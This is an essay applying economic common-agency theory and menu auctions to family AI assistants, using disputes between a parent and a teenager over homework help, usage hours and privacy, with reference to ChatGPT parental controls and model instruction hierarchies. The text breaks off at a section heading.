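# Common agency and the family AI assistant: whose instructions prevail when parent and child disagree

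## One assistant, two principals

In economics, an agent is a party that acts on behalf of another, the principal, under the principal's instructions or incentives. A builder is the agent of a homeowner, and managers are the agents of a company's shareholders. Most of the theory concerns one principal and one agent, and the problems that arise when the agent has its own aims or knows things the principal does not. Common agency is the harder case, in which several principals separately try to influence one agent. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) was an early step towards a general theory of it.

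Suppose a chemical plant answers to two regulators. An environmental agency wants less waste in the river and offers the plant $100,000 to cut production. A regional government wants jobs and offers it $100,000 not to. The two offers cancel, so the plant's manager carries on as before. Bernheim and Whinston build their analysis on this possibility. The agent in their model responds only to the total offer, so each principal can cancel the others' offers and substitute the total it wants the agent to face. An equilibrium is a set of offers, together with the agent's response, in which no principal could do better by changing only its own offer.

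Common agency, by definition, requires the principals to act separately. Stockholders often disagree, but Bernheim and Whinston count them as one principal because they have procedures for reaching a single decision about what to pay the managers. Likewise, if a parent and a child agree on rules and give them to an AI assistant, the assistant has one principal. The Embassy of Good Science's *A case on using AI systems as personal and family virtual assistants*, an ethics teaching case about a fictional household assistant named Aurora, recommends something similar, that families agree on shared rules for how the assistant handles personal preferences and information. This is sensible advice, but if the family can't agree and parent and child instruct the assistant separately, they have a common agency problem.

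### A family and three disputes

In July 2026, Axios' *AI moves into family life* reported a Lurie Children's Hospital survey in which 81% of parents said they had used AI to help with parenting tasks. The Pew Research Center has found that 64% of US teenagers use chatbots, mostly for research and schoolwork. "The unit of impact is often the family, not the individual users," Daniel Zhang of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence told Axios. These figures show parents and teenagers using AI in the same homes, but not that they use the same assistant. In one Ohio family the article describes, the mother confided in Alexa, one daughter talked to ChatGPT and the other briefly tried a mental health chatbot.

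Assistants that whole households share have begun to arrive, though. In September, *The new CC, an AI agent built for families* (Shane, 2026) announced that Google was expanding its experimental agent CC from individuals to groups, starting with households. CC has its own Google account, and up to six people can share it. *This Google AI experiment wants to become your family's unpaid intern* (Oberoi, 2026) explains that CC can access only what each of them chooses to pass on. It keeps a family calendar, fills in permission slips and plans meals, but does not submit forms or make payments on its own. *Google Turns CC Into a Family AI Agent* (Blake, 2026) reports that Google limits the family version to adults in the United States and that CC responds only to members of the group. A 15-year-old therefore can't give CC instructions, but CC can keep track of the teenager through school emails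 that the parents forward.

*Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety* (2025) examined what parents and children would hope for from a household AI agent. Participants imagined a household manager that would organize chores and filter digital communications. They also imagined a private tutor, which the children particularly valued, and a kind of family therapist to whom children could bring subjects they found hard to raise with their parents. Each role is reasonable on its own, but an assistant that filled all three would have to filter a child's messages for the parents while keeping the same child's confidences.

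So consider a parent and a 15-year-old who both give instructions to one assistant, and who disagree about three things.

- **Homework.** The child wants full answers. The parent wants guided help, meaning hints, questions and checking, with the child doing the actual work.
- **Hours.** The parent wants the assistant to stop at 9 p.m. on school nights, and the child wants 11 p.m.
- **Privacy.** The child talks to the assistant about friends, moods and worries, and wants none of it passed on. The parent wants to know what these conversations are about.

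When parent and child disagree about hours, a time in between, such as 10 p.m., is an obvious compromise to try. Homework help can also be adjusted by degree, but the right amount may vary by subject and by how close the deadline is. Privacy is different because the assistant can't undo telling the parent something, whereas it can still share later what it withholds now.

Parents may also want more AI use than their children do. *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More and Encourage Their Children to Do the Same* (Diliberti, 2026) drew on surveys of about 1,000 American parents and 1,800 teenagers and found that better-off parents use AI more and encourage their teenagers to use it more. In some homes, a parent presumably pushes AI on a child who is reluctant to use it for homework. Common agency theory applies in either case, as long as parent and child want different things from the same agent.

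### Delegated and intrinsic agency

Economists divide common agency into two kinds, but they have used two different criteria to do so. Bernheim and Whinston distinguish the kinds by where the agent's power to decide comes from. In delegated common agency, several parties voluntarily hand a decision to the same agent, as manufacturers do when they sell through one broker. In 1972, merchandise agents and brokers handled over $85 billion of the $695 billion in American wholesale trade. In intrinsic common agency, the agent already holds the decision and other people try to influence it. Examples are the chemical plant and a brand manager who reports to both a marketing and a finance vice-president.

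*Decomposing Common Agency* (Feng, 2026), a later theoretical paper, classifies agency by what the agent can refuse. Agency is intrinsic if the agent must deal with all the principals or none, and delegated if it can deal with some and opt out of others. A shopper who can buy from one store and ignore its rival is in the delegated position. The plant is in the intrinsic position, because it can close but can't stay open and answer to only one of its regulators.

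The later test is easier to apply to software, and it gives a mixed result for a family arrangement. Suppose the parent and child have separate accounts, linked so that the parent can manage some of the child's settings. The company could serve either of them without the other, and the child could open a different chatbot with no link at all, so in those respects the arrangement looks delegated. While the link lasts, however, the child's account has one closing time, which binds the child whichever of them chose it, and a summary of a private conversation either reaches the parent or doesn't. Within the link, the assistant can't serve one without affecting the other, which looks intrinsic. A shared speaker with one group of settings for everybody is even closer to the intrinsic case.

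Under the older test, the assistant appears to be delegated, since software has no inherent authority over anyone's bedtime. But "voluntarily" describes the parent better than the child. A 15-year-old who accepts a link because the phone depends on it has handed over a decision only in a weak sense.

The power to walk away limits what anyone can demand. Bernheim and Whinston assume that any principal can keep the agent from taking part, so in equilibrium each principal must do at least as well as it would with no agent. Something similar holds at home. The parent can cancel the subscription, and although the child usually can't, the child can stop using the assistant, which for homework has much the same effect. Who can formally end the link varies by product.

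### Where a family departs from the textbook

A parent cares how things turn out for the child. The textbook principal has no such concern: in Bernheim and Whinston's model each principal counts its own monetary payoff and what it pays the agent, and the other principals' gains don't enter. For a parent one might write

$$U_P(x) = v(x) + \lambda B(x),$$

where $x$ is what the assistant does, $v(x)$ is what that means for the parent's own life (a quieter evening, say), $B(x)$ is how good the parent thinks it is for the child, and $\lambda$ is how heavily the parent weighs the child's good. It would be natural to expect a large $\lambda$ to bring the two together. It would do so if $B$ were simply what the child wants. In the dispute over hours it isn't: the child prefers 11 p.m., and the parent, thinking of sleep, believes that 9 p.m. is better for the child. A higher $\lambda$ then makes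 the parent fight harder. Much of the trouble in families probably has this form, and it means that a more devoted parent is not automatically easier for an assistant to satisfy.

Feng's central results cover principals who each care only about their own outcome and the agent's type, meaning what the agent knows and the principals do not. When each principal cares about the whole result, the method needs extra assumptions about how the agent would choose from menus that no principal offers in equilibrium. Feng acknowledges that these assumptions are substantive restrictions and do not follow from rationality.

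The child is both a principal and the person the arrangement is supposed to protect, whereas a chemical plant isn't expected to look after its regulators. A family assistant that refuses to write the child's essay disobeys the child but may still serve the child's interests. That depends on whether the request is good evidence of those interests, which is plausible for some requests and not for others. The parent's aim also differs from that of the environmental agency, which wants to change what the plant itself does. The parent is trying to manage the other principal, the child, through the assistant, and the child can see this happening.

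The textbook also assumes payment. Bernheim and Whinston's principals influence the agent with money, which also lets them in effect compensate one another through the agent. An assistant has no use for money, so the parent can't pay it to close at nine and the child can't outbid the parent for the extra two hours. The subscription fee goes to the company and doesn't change with each evening's decision. The child can still offer to do the dishes in return for a later cut-off, but that is a bargain with the parent, and the assistant has no part in it unless someone designs a role for it. The famous results about competing offers with payments therefore don't carry over unchanged, and the parts of the theory that don't involve money become more important.

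Finally, there is the company. In the textbook the agent arrives with preferences of its own and the principals work around them. Here the company that builds the assistant writes its objectives, and has interests in the outcome as well, which makes it a third principal with an unusual advantage. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, describe an assistant with several users as choosing the action $a$ that maximizes

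$$\sum_i w_i U_i(a),$$

where $U_i$ is how well the action serves user $i$ and $w_i$ is that user's priority weight, subject to hard rules about whose requests take precedence and who may see what. In their framework the weights come from outside. For a family product "outside" mostly means the company, even where it leaves some of the choice to the parent.

A company that earns more when people use its assistant more has some reason to favour use at 11 p.m., and one that fears lawsuits has some reason to favour sharing information with parents. In *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) warn that developers may steer agents towards their own interests in ways that users can't see. Their example is Amazon's shopping agent, whose users do not learn how it weighs Amazon's products against the alternatives. They propose a legal duty of loyalty that would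 require companies to act in their users' best interests within the task at hand. That would help when the company's interests conflict with the family's, but it doesn't by itself settle what loyalty requires when one user asks for the other's conversations.

### Three meanings of "prevail"

"Whose instructions prevail when parent and child disagree?" can be a question about a product, a request for a prediction, or a moral question. People easily confuse the three, and an answer to one can be useless for the others.

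For a given product, one can find out whose instructions actually prevail by reading the settings and testing the software. If a closing time is set by an ordinary timer that no conversation can change, the answer is clear. Homework help is harder to predict because it depends on how a language model (the kind of AI system behind these assistants) handles conflicting requests, and developers have mostly designed such models for one user at a time. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) makes the same complaint about AI agents in general, arguing that researchers train and test agents as if the person in front of the agent is the person it serves. Yang and colleagues trace this assumption to the format of the data, which typically has a single slot for "the user". When two people speak, the software usually puts both people's messages in that slot, labelled with their names.

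Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on conflicts such as a chief executive ordering a halt to a project while an engineer asks to continue it. Even leading models often failed to keep their priorities stable. A household could well be harder than an office with a clear ranking, because family members often dispute the ranking itself. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 14 openly available models and found that when two lines in the same message conflicted, the models followed the first between 72% and 95% of the time. When the instructions came in separate messages, they followed the first only 23% to 63% of the time. If a family product pasted the parent's rule and the child's request together, the order of the text might affect the outcome more than anybody's authority.

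As a prediction, the question is whose instructions would prevail in equilibrium, once everyone has adjusted to everyone else. The answer can differ sharply from what a reader would expect from the settings page. Suppose the parent can demand full transcripts of the child's conversations, and values transcripts at 10, alerts about serious danger alone at 6, and hearing nothing at 0. The child will put up with alerts, but will respond to a demand for transcripts by taking all private talk to another chatbot. A parent who demands transcripts therefore ends up with 0, and a parent who sees this coming asks for alerts and gets 6. The product followed the parent's instructions throughout, but the outcome is much closer to what the child wanted because the child could leave.

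An equilibrium is of limited help in deciding whose instructions should prevail morally, because it describes what people will settle for given the power they happen to have. In the example, a child with a second phone gets more privacy than a child without one, but it is hard to believe that having the phone gives a child a better claim to privacy.

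## Who controls the settings and who can end the link

The simplest way for an assistant to handle conflicting instructions is a precedence rule, a fixed ranking of whose instruction wins. The assistant works down the ranking. If $A_0$ is everything it could do, and $S_i$ is the set of options that party $i$'s instruction allows, then after taking party $i$'s instruction into account the assistant keeps

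$$A_i = \begin{cases} A_{i-1} \cap S_i & \text{if at least one option remains,} \\ A_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The assistant applies instructions in order of rank, each narrowing the options left by the last, and ignores any instruction that would leave none. Suppose the company ranks first, the parent second and the child third. The company allows any closing time, the parent allows only 9 p.m. and the child allows only 11 p.m. No time satisfies both parent and child, so the assistant ignores the child's instruction and closes at 9 p.m. If the parent had allowed any time up to 10:30 p.m., the child could have chosen 10 p.m.

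Giving the parent a higher rank is different from giving the parent a larger weight in a sum like the one Yang and colleagues use. Suppose that on the night before an exam, the two extra hours are worth 8 to the child and −2 to the parent. If the parent's weight is 3 and the child's is 1, the child's weighted gain of 8 exceeds the parent's weighted loss of 6, so the assistant stays open. Under a precedence rule it closes, even if the hours are worth 800 to the child. The rule is attractive to a company because nobody has to measure how much anyone cares, and the child gains nothing by exaggerating. Its drawback is that it ignores how much the child needs the extra time before an exam.

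A party who gives no instruction places no limits on the other party. If the parent never mentions a closing time, the child's choice of 11 p.m. stands, even though the parent ranks higher. A product's default settings can therefore matter as much as how it ranks parent and child.

### What a parent can set in ChatGPT

OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT in September 2025. They apply only after parent and child link their accounts. According to OpenAI's help page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, either person can send the invitation, but the link starts only when the other accepts.

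The parent then manages eleven settings. Eight are normally on at the start:

- a safeguard that reduces sensitive content
- the use of the child's conversations to improve OpenAI's models
- saved memories
- Health, a feature that can connect to health data
- network access for code that ChatGPT runs
- a built-in web browser
- voice
- image generation

The other three are off by default. Study mode has ChatGPT guide a student with hints and questions, study hours set when new conversations start in that mode, and quiet hours set when the child can't use ChatGPT at all. These are the settings that affect the family's disputes over homework and hours. If a parent links the accounts but leaves them off, the child can still ask for full answers at 11 p.m., although the parent has the higher rank in both disputes.

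The parent sets when quiet hours start and end, and can add further blocks. The child can see which settings are on but can't change them while the link lasts, so a parent's choice of 9 p.m. prevails within the linked account.

Who controls homework help is less clear. Study mode and study hours determine how new conversations begin, but neither blocks ordinary use. For *ChatGPT for Teens*, Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, gave ChatGPT a set of geometry problems and a history writing task, 40 times on each of two accounts, before and after OpenAI launched a new version for teenagers in August 2026. After the launch, a "Show me the answer" option appeared in 43% of responses on a 13-year-old's linked account with study hours on. Testers could also leave study mode from within the chat, without changing the parent's settings, and ChatGPT then completed every assignment.

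With study mode off, ChatGPT displayed a reminder about responsible homework in 91% of the 80 runs but did the homework in all 80. Before the launch, it did the homework about 80% of the time. The underlying model may have changed between the two rounds, so the new version didn't necessarily cause the increase. Still, a parent who wants guided help gets it only if the child goes along. OpenAI describes the answer option as giving teenagers agency over how they learn. That description is fair, but the option also gives the child the final say on a matter the parent may think the schedule has settled.

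Health differs from both patterns because the parent and child each have a veto. The parent can turn it off, but when it is on, the child decides which data sources to connect. Whether the parent ranks above the child varies from one setting to the next.

Parents can also change some settings by asking ChatGPT, which displays the requested change for the parent to "Allow" or "Deny". A child can ask ChatGPT which controls apply but can't change them this way. Parents can't change quiet hours or study hours this way either and have to use the settings menu. This probably helps with the dispute over bedtime, because a language model that could move the closing time might misunderstand a request or give in to a persistent one, which a timer can't do.

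### What happens when someone leaves

Either person can end the link at any time, so the parent outranks the child only as long as the child accepts the link. If the child ends it, OpenAI notifies the parent, who can no longer manage the child's settings or receive safety notifications (alerts about a few serious dangers).

A small calculation shows what this does to the parent's bargaining position. Let $c(r)$ be what a rule $r$ costs the child, and let $k$ be what unlinking costs the child once the parent has received the notice, perhaps an argument or a week without the phone. A child who thinks only about these costs stays linked if

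$$c(r) \le k.$$

Suppose closing at 9 p.m. lowers the child's payoff by 4, closing at 10 p.m. lowers it by 2, and closing at 11 p.m. doesn't lower it at all. If $k = 3$, the child ends the link when the parent insists on 9 p.m., and the parent loses both the closing time and the alerts. A parent who foresees this sets 10 p.m. If $k = 5$, the child keeps the link even with a 9 p.m. closing time. If $k = 0$, because the parent ignores the notice or wouldn't act on it, the child keeps the link only under a rule that doesn't lower the child's payoff.

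Real 15-year-olds are not this calculating, and many would never unlink over an hour of screen time. But the example shows where the parent's power comes from. Almost all of $k$ comes from the household, and OpenAI contributes the notice. Without it, a child could unlink quietly and face no consequences until the parent happened to check. The parent also loses the alerts when the child unlinks, so a parent who values them highly has a reason to be lenient about the closing time.

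A child who unlinks can also keep using ChatGPT. The parent can't prevent this by cancelling a subscription, because ChatGPT has a free version.

A teenager can link with only one parent at a time, though a parent can link with several teenagers. If two parents disagree about the settings, the parent without the link can't change them and must persuade the other. The teenager can also unlink from the stricter parent and invite the more lenient one. The stricter parent will be notified of the unlinking but can't use ChatGPT to prevent the new link.

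The parent's authority over the account ends when ChatGPT identifies the account holder as 18 or older. OpenAI then notifies both people, removes the parental controls and turns off the protections for teenagers. The parent may be able to send a new invitation, which the account holder can decline. The parent's powers don't decrease as the child approaches 18, and the help page describes the same controls for a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old.

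### The provider floor

A 15-year-old who unlinks still gets the teenage version of ChatGPT. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI automatically places users in this version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18. The version's protections concerning self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities and explicit content apply with or without a link.

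These protections for teenagers form a provider floor, which the company sets and neither parent nor child can switch off. The safeguard that reduces sensitive content isn't strictly part of the floor, because a linked parent may be able to turn it off, though the child can't. After unlinking, the floor remains, parental alerts stop, and the child can set study hours and quiet hours alone. If the parent had turned Health off, that restriction also ends.

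If a family never links accounts, or a child ends the link, only the baseline protections remain, so their reliability matters a good deal. Common Sense Media ran more than 4,000 prompts in two rounds of testing and rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. ChatGPT kept refusing explicit sexual roleplay, but the teenage version failed to point to help in more than a quarter of the mental health conversations where psychiatrists had judged in advance that it should.

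A second problem is recognizing who is a teenager. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) commits the company to giving users the under-18 experience by default when it is not confident of their age. Common Sense Media found that accounts registered to adults never moved to the teenage version over many days of testing, even when testers told ChatGPT that they were 13 and it acknowledged this. Those were test accounts with scripted conversations, and OpenAI's software may do better with real users, whose habits give it more evidence of their age. But if the software fails to identify a child as under 18, neither the parent's settings nor the minimum protections for teenagers apply.

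### How many families use the link

ChatGPT is the chatbot American children mention most. In a 2026 survey that Common Sense Media cites, 40% of all 9- to 17-year-olds named it. Neither OpenAI's help page nor its August announcement gives a figure for how many of them have a linked parent.

Indirect evidence suggests that few families link accounts. All three experts who discuss the new version in Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* regard the need to link accounts as a weakness. "Most parents, overwhelmingly, do not avail themselves" of oversight tools, says Josh Golin of Fairplay, a non-profit that campaigns for children's safety online. He blames companies for making the tools hard to find and use. The article also describes a test of 86 safety features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, in which 51 either did not work as described or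 were difficult to use. None of this measures how many families link accounts on ChatGPT, and parents may take more trouble over a chatbot than over a video app.

Even in a family that has linked accounts, the settings don't apply when the child uses another account or another company's chatbot. In the calculation above, this further limits what the parent can demand, because the child can stay linked, avoid the argument, and do the late-night homework elsewhere.

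Golin proposes starting from the most protective setting, including a built-in time limit that a parent can change. Under a precedence rule, this would change what happens when a parent does nothing. Quiet hours are now off until a parent turns them on, which favours the child. With a built-in limit of, say, 10 p.m., the limit would apply by default, and a parent who preferred 11 would have to change it. This would disadvantage teenagers who have a good reason to be up late and no parent willing to set up an account. The company would also be setting a bedtime for millions of households, which some parents would welcome and others resent.

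OpenAI says teenagers get the protective version automatically. Lauren Jonas, its head of youth and families, told Engadget that a teenager doesn't need to create a new account or change anything. The company confirmed that it limits parental alerts to linked accounts for now and promised more testing with experts and families. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Common Sense Media's response on launch day, Torney and Radesky called age-appropriate versions the right direction and asked for evidence that the safeguards work. By the end of September, Common Sense Media had done its own tests and was calling on OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it could offer them a safe version.

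### Younger children on a shared speaker

OpenAI requires ChatGPT's users to be at least 13. Google lets younger children use its older voice assistant, Google Assistant, on shared speakers and displays. According to Google's help page for parents, a parent adds the child's account and voice to the device and can then set controls through Family Link, Google's app for supervising children's accounts. The device applies the child's settings when it recognizes the child's voice.

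A child of ten can unlink their own voice from the speaker, and in that respect has more freedom to leave than a teenager. Unlinking doesn't end Google's supervision of the child's account, but the speaker no longer recognizes the child. Google warns that the child might then be able to reach content that the controls would otherwise restrict.

| | Linked ChatGPT accounts, ages 13 to 17 | Google Assistant on a shared device, under 13 |
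|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | The parent, for eleven settings; OpenAI, for the teenage protections | The parent, through Google's apps |
| What the child can change | None of the eleven settings while linked | Whether the device gives personal results, such as calendar events |
| What the parent sees | The settings, but not the conversations | The personal-results setting, but no notice when the child changes it |
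| Who can leave | Either person; OpenAI notifies the parent if the child does | The parent can remove the child's voice, and so can the child |
| What remains afterwards | The teenage protections | A device that no longer recognizes the child |

The last row shows the most important difference. When the ChatGPT link ends, the account still belongs to a teenager, and the protections stay with it. When a child's voice is no longer registered on a speaker, the speaker cannot detect that a child is talking. Parents can also limit a particular device to family-friendly answers, which may be more reliable in a shared kitchen but might restrict the adults as well.

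Google has since made the parent's side easier to use. On December 1, 2026, *Ask Family Link makes managing parental controls easier* (Brooks, 2026) introduced an assistant, built on Google's Gemini models, that parents can ask to adjust controls, look into their children's screen time and give guidance on supervising them. If Golin is right that parents neglect controls because they are hard to use, the assistant could lead more of them to use the controls. Google presents it as a tool for parents, but a child who wants a later bedtime may need an adviser too.

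### Where a parent stands in the chain of command

The controls described so far belong to the product around the language model. Companies also rank the instructions that reach the model itself. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, calls this ranking the chain of command. The version of October 2025 has five levels of authority:

1. **Root:** fixed rules that nobody can override in a conversation.
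2. **System:** rules that OpenAI sets and can vary, for instance by the user's age.
3. **Developer:** instructions from those who build applications on OpenAI's models.
4. **User:** instructions from the people who use the product.
5. **Guideline:** defaults that context alone can override.

Material that the model reads, such as a quoted passage or a software tool's output, has no authority unless a higher instruction grants it. The model is supposed to gather all the instructions that might apply and discard any that conflict with a higher-level one. If two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one takes precedence.

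Parents do not appear in this list. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) again names only OpenAI, developers and users as sources of instructions. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention no new level in their summaries of the December 2025 and August 2026 revisions. The December revision did add principles for users under 18, which encourage involving parents and other trusted adults as people to turn to when there is a credible risk.

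A parent's authority over the model depends on where the software puts the parent's instructions. For example, a parent may want the assistant to "give hints, not full answers". If a family app places this rule in a developer message, it outranks the child's request for a finished essay. If the parent types it into a conversation that the child later continues, both instructions are at the user level and the child's prevails because it came later. If the parent writes it in a family calendar that the assistant consults, it has no authority by default. The parent's wording is the same in each case, so the company or the developer has chosen which outcome the family gets.

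OpenAI can reasonably argue that the document covers only the model, not the entire product. Quiet hours don't need a place in the chain of command, because the software shuts the child out. The argument is weaker for homework help, where the parent's wish concerns what the model writes and so has to reach the model.

Another part of OpenAI's reasoning fits families poorly. The company gives developers broad latitude, trusting that those who impose overly restrictive rules on users will do worse in an open market. This assumes that the restricted users choose the product. In many families, the parent chooses the product the child uses, so a homework app may well sell better because it is strict.

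Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, takes a similar approach. In *Claude's constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith set out the values and behaviour the company intends Claude to have. The chapter *Understanding Principals* distinguishes three main types of principal, who each receive a different kind of trust: Anthropic, operators (businesses and individuals that build products on Claude) and users. Anthropic has the highest authority. "Parent" isn't one of the three types, so a parent and a child typing to the same assistant would presumably both be users, and the operator of a family product would have to tell Claude that the parent is in charge of the child's homework.

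### Twelve families with one account

Some families have no link because parent and child share an account. The message format in the October 2025 *Model Spec* records whether a message comes from a user, a developer or OpenAI, but has no field for which person typed it. Unless family members identify themselves, a child's request for a finished essay looks the same as a parent's, so the assistant can't apply a rule about whose instructions prevail.

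Zhang, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Families’ Use and Mediation of Generative AI*, analysed interviews with 12 American families in which a parent shared a ChatGPT account with family members. The interviews come from an earlier study and appear to predate ChatGPT's parental controls. The video interviews lasted 45 to 90 minutes and covered how families shared the account, what conflicts arose and what parents did about safety.

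The software did not rank the parent's instructions against the child's, so most of the parents did so themselves. Eight of the 12 families restricted content or set age limits on devices or accounts, eight monitored their children's devices, and eight managed screen time or access to devices. One parent set limits at the internet router. In six families the parent restricted access to ChatGPT, for example by requiring the child to ask first, and in four the child used it only with a parent. One parent checked the child's prompts before the child submitted them.

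Unlike linked accounts, these methods don't depend on the software knowing who is speaking, because a parent sitting next to the child already knows. But they take a lot of the parent's time, and most would be hard to sustain with a 15-year-old. Only three of the 12 families had a child aged 13 to 16 in the interviews, and the other children were 8 to 12.

The three families with older children differed widely in how they handled ChatGPT. In one, the parent set no rules, trusted the son and thought he should learn to navigate technology himself. In another, the parent discussed rules with the child, required permission and sat in on the use. The third had two teenagers who normally used ChatGPT on a shared family computer, and the family used variations of the same passwords so that they could all get into each other's accounts. These teenagers would have found it difficult to have a private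 conversation with the assistant, whatever any company promised about parents' access to chats.

The twelve families had already agreed to share an account, so they don't represent families in conflict, and Zhang and colleagues present their results as preliminary. The interviews may also understate disagreement, because parents and children took part together. One child did admit to opening another account at school to look up math problems without telling the parent, because this wasn't allowed. The parent laughed and praised the child's honesty. Children who expected a worse reaction may well have kept such things to themselves.

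## Competing offers: the menu auction

A precedence rule ignores how much each side cares. An economist would first think of letting each side pay for what it wants, because people who care more will usually pay more. In *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence*, Bernheim and Whinston (1986) worked out what happens when several principals do this at once with the same agent.

Their leading example is a government that wants a large construction project. Each contractor submits a list of prices for different designs and parts of the job, and the government picks the combination it likes best. They also mention diners who tip a waiter for prompt service, and professors who share a secretary and compete for a place in the queue. In each case the bidders offer menus, meaning lists that attach a payment to every option.

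### How the auction works

The auction has three steps.

1. Each principal $i$ names a payment $f_i(s)$ for every action $s$ that the agent could take. A payment can be zero but not negative.
2. The agent adds up the payments for each action, subtracts $d(s)$, its own cost of taking that action, and takes the action with the highest result.
3. Each principal pays what it named for that action and nothing for the others.

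If action $s$ is worth $v_i(s)$ to principal $i$, that principal ends up with $v_i(s) - f_i(s)$. As before, the offers are in equilibrium when no principal could gain by changing only its own list. Bernheim and Whinston assume that the principals know one another's values, although the agent needn't know them.

Many sets of offers pass this test, and some lead to poor choices. Bernheim and Whinston therefore concentrate on truthful schedules, which have the form

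$$f_i(s) = \max\bigl(0,\; v_i(s) - n_i\bigr),$$

where $n_i$ is the net payoff that the principal keeps. A principal who values one option at 8 and another at 6, and keeps 3, offers 5 and 3. The offers are truthful about the difference between the options, not about their full value. Such a principal doesn't mind which of the two the agent picks, because either leaves 3.

When every schedule is truthful, the agent picks the action with the greatest joint value, meaning the sum of the principals' values minus the agent's cost. For the chosen action, the payments add up to the principals' combined value minus what they keep, $\sum_i n_i$. For any other action, the payments add up to at least that action's combined value minus the same $\sum_i n_i$, because offers can't go below zero. So if another action had a greater joint value, the agent would have earned more from it and chosen it instead.

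Bernheim and Whinston point out that rival manufacturers who sell through one sales agent could end up with the marketing plan they would have chosen as a cartel, even though the manufacturers make no agreement and nobody tries to maximize joint value.

### The homework auction

Suppose the assistant can give full answers, guided help or no help with an essay, and has no costs of its own. The parent would most like the child to work alone and the child would most like full answers, but both also see value in guided help. The table gives their values in dollars, followed by their truthful offers.

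| | Full answers | Guided help | No help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the parent | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Value to the child | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Joint value | 7 | **10** | 8 |
| Parent's offer | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Child's offer | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Total offered | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With two principals and an agent that has no preferences, there is only one truthful equilibrium. Each principal keeps the greatest joint value minus the most that the other could get from any option. The parent keeps $10 - 7 = 3$ and the child keeps $10 - 8 = 2$. For each option, each principal offers its value to them minus the amount they keep, or zero if the result is negative, as shown in the table.

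All three options pay the assistant 5, and it breaks the tie by choosing guided help. No other choice would last. If the assistant chose no help, the child would be left with 0 and could keep 1.99 instead by adding a cent to the offer for guided help. If it chose full answers, the parent could keep 2.99 by adding a cent to the parent's own offer for guided help.

The parent can't do better than 3. To get the assistant to give no help, the parent would have to outbid the child's 5 for full answers, which leaves $8 - 5 = 3$. If the parent reduces both offers, the highest total goes to full answers, which are worth nothing to the parent. The child can't do better than 2 either. Full answers would cost the child 5, leaving $7 - 5 = 2$, and if the child reduces every offer, the assistant gives no help.

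The parent and child each pay the amount the other loses from their involvement. Without the parent, the child would get full answers, worth 7 to the child, instead of guided help, worth 4, so the parent pays 3. Without the child, the parent would get an outcome worth 8 instead of 6, so the child pays 2. The same pattern appears in the Groves–Clarke mechanism, a procedure for choosing public projects in which people report their values and pay for the losses they impose on others. Nobody can gain by misreporting in that procedure, whatever the others do. In a menu auction, however, people pay what they bid, so each side's best offer depends on what the other offers.

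This makes it important to assume that each side knows the other's values. Suppose the child thinks that no help is worth 7 to the parent, when it is really worth 8. The child then expects to keep 3 and offers 4, 1 and 0. With the parent's offers of 0, 3 and 5, the totals are 4, 4 and 5, so the assistant gives no help and the child gets nothing. Contractors who regularly bid against each other may know their rivals' costs to within a small margin. Parents and teenagers usually know what the other wants, but probably not how much it is worth in dollars.

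### Who receives the five dollars

The assistant has no use for money, so someone has to decide where the 5 goes, and that decision largely determines whether the auction benefits the family.

If the 5 they pay disappears, the family gets homework help worth 10 but keeps only 5 of that value, 3 for the parent and 2 for the child. Under a precedence rule that let the parent decide, the assistant would give no help and nobody would pay, so the parent would have 8 and the child 0. The auction picks the better action but leaves the family with a total of 5 instead of 8. Even letting the child decide would leave them with 7. The child prefers the auction to the parent's rule because the child gains 2, but the parent loses 5.

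Bernheim and Whinston show that the agent's payment rises with the conflict between the principals, so the company profits from family disagreements if it keeps the money. Suppose full answers become worth 9 to the child instead of 7. Guided help still has the greatest joint value, so the assistant still gives it, but the parent must now pay 5 for it instead of 3. The company collects 7 in total, and the child still keeps 2. The child would gain only if the change were large enough to alter the choice. If full answers were worth 11, the assistant would give them, and the child would pay 8 and keep 3.

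In a worse version of the dispute over hours, closing at 9, 10 or 11 p.m. is worth 4, 2 or 0 to the parent and 0, 2 or 4 to the child. Every closing time then has a joint value of 4, so the choice doesn't affect the family's total. Each side offers the company its full value for every closing time, so the company collects 4 and the family keeps nothing. If the parent and child had tossed a coin instead of making offers, the family would have kept the full 4.

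Parent and child might try to avoid this by agreeing to offer nothing, but each would then want to break the agreement, since a single cent would buy the parent a 9 p.m. closing time. *Common Agency and Coordination* (Dixit, Grossman and Helpman, 1997) finds the same problem in lobbying. In its model, interest groups promise contributions to a government in return for cash transfers. If one group stops paying, the government can redirect that group's transfer to another group, which returns the whole sum as a contribution under its truthful schedule. No group therefore has any leverage, and with two or more groups the government captures all the gain. The groups would all be better off under a constitution that banned lobbying for transfers, but without one, each wants to lobby. A family could likewise decide in advance to rule out offers over bedtime.

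The money could also go back to the family, preferably split equally. Returning exactly what each person had paid would make offers free, and both would name enormous sums. With an equal split in the homework example, each would receive 2.50, leaving the parent with 5.50 and the child with 4.50, and the offers in the table would still be in equilibrium. The parent could still switch to no help by paying 5, but would end up with the same $8 - 5 + 2.50 = 5.50$. Adding a dollar to the total still costs whoever adds it 50 cents, so neither wants to raise the bidding. On these numbers the family gets the best action and keeps all 10, but both must still know each other's values and choose truthful schedules.

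### When each side bids only for its favourite

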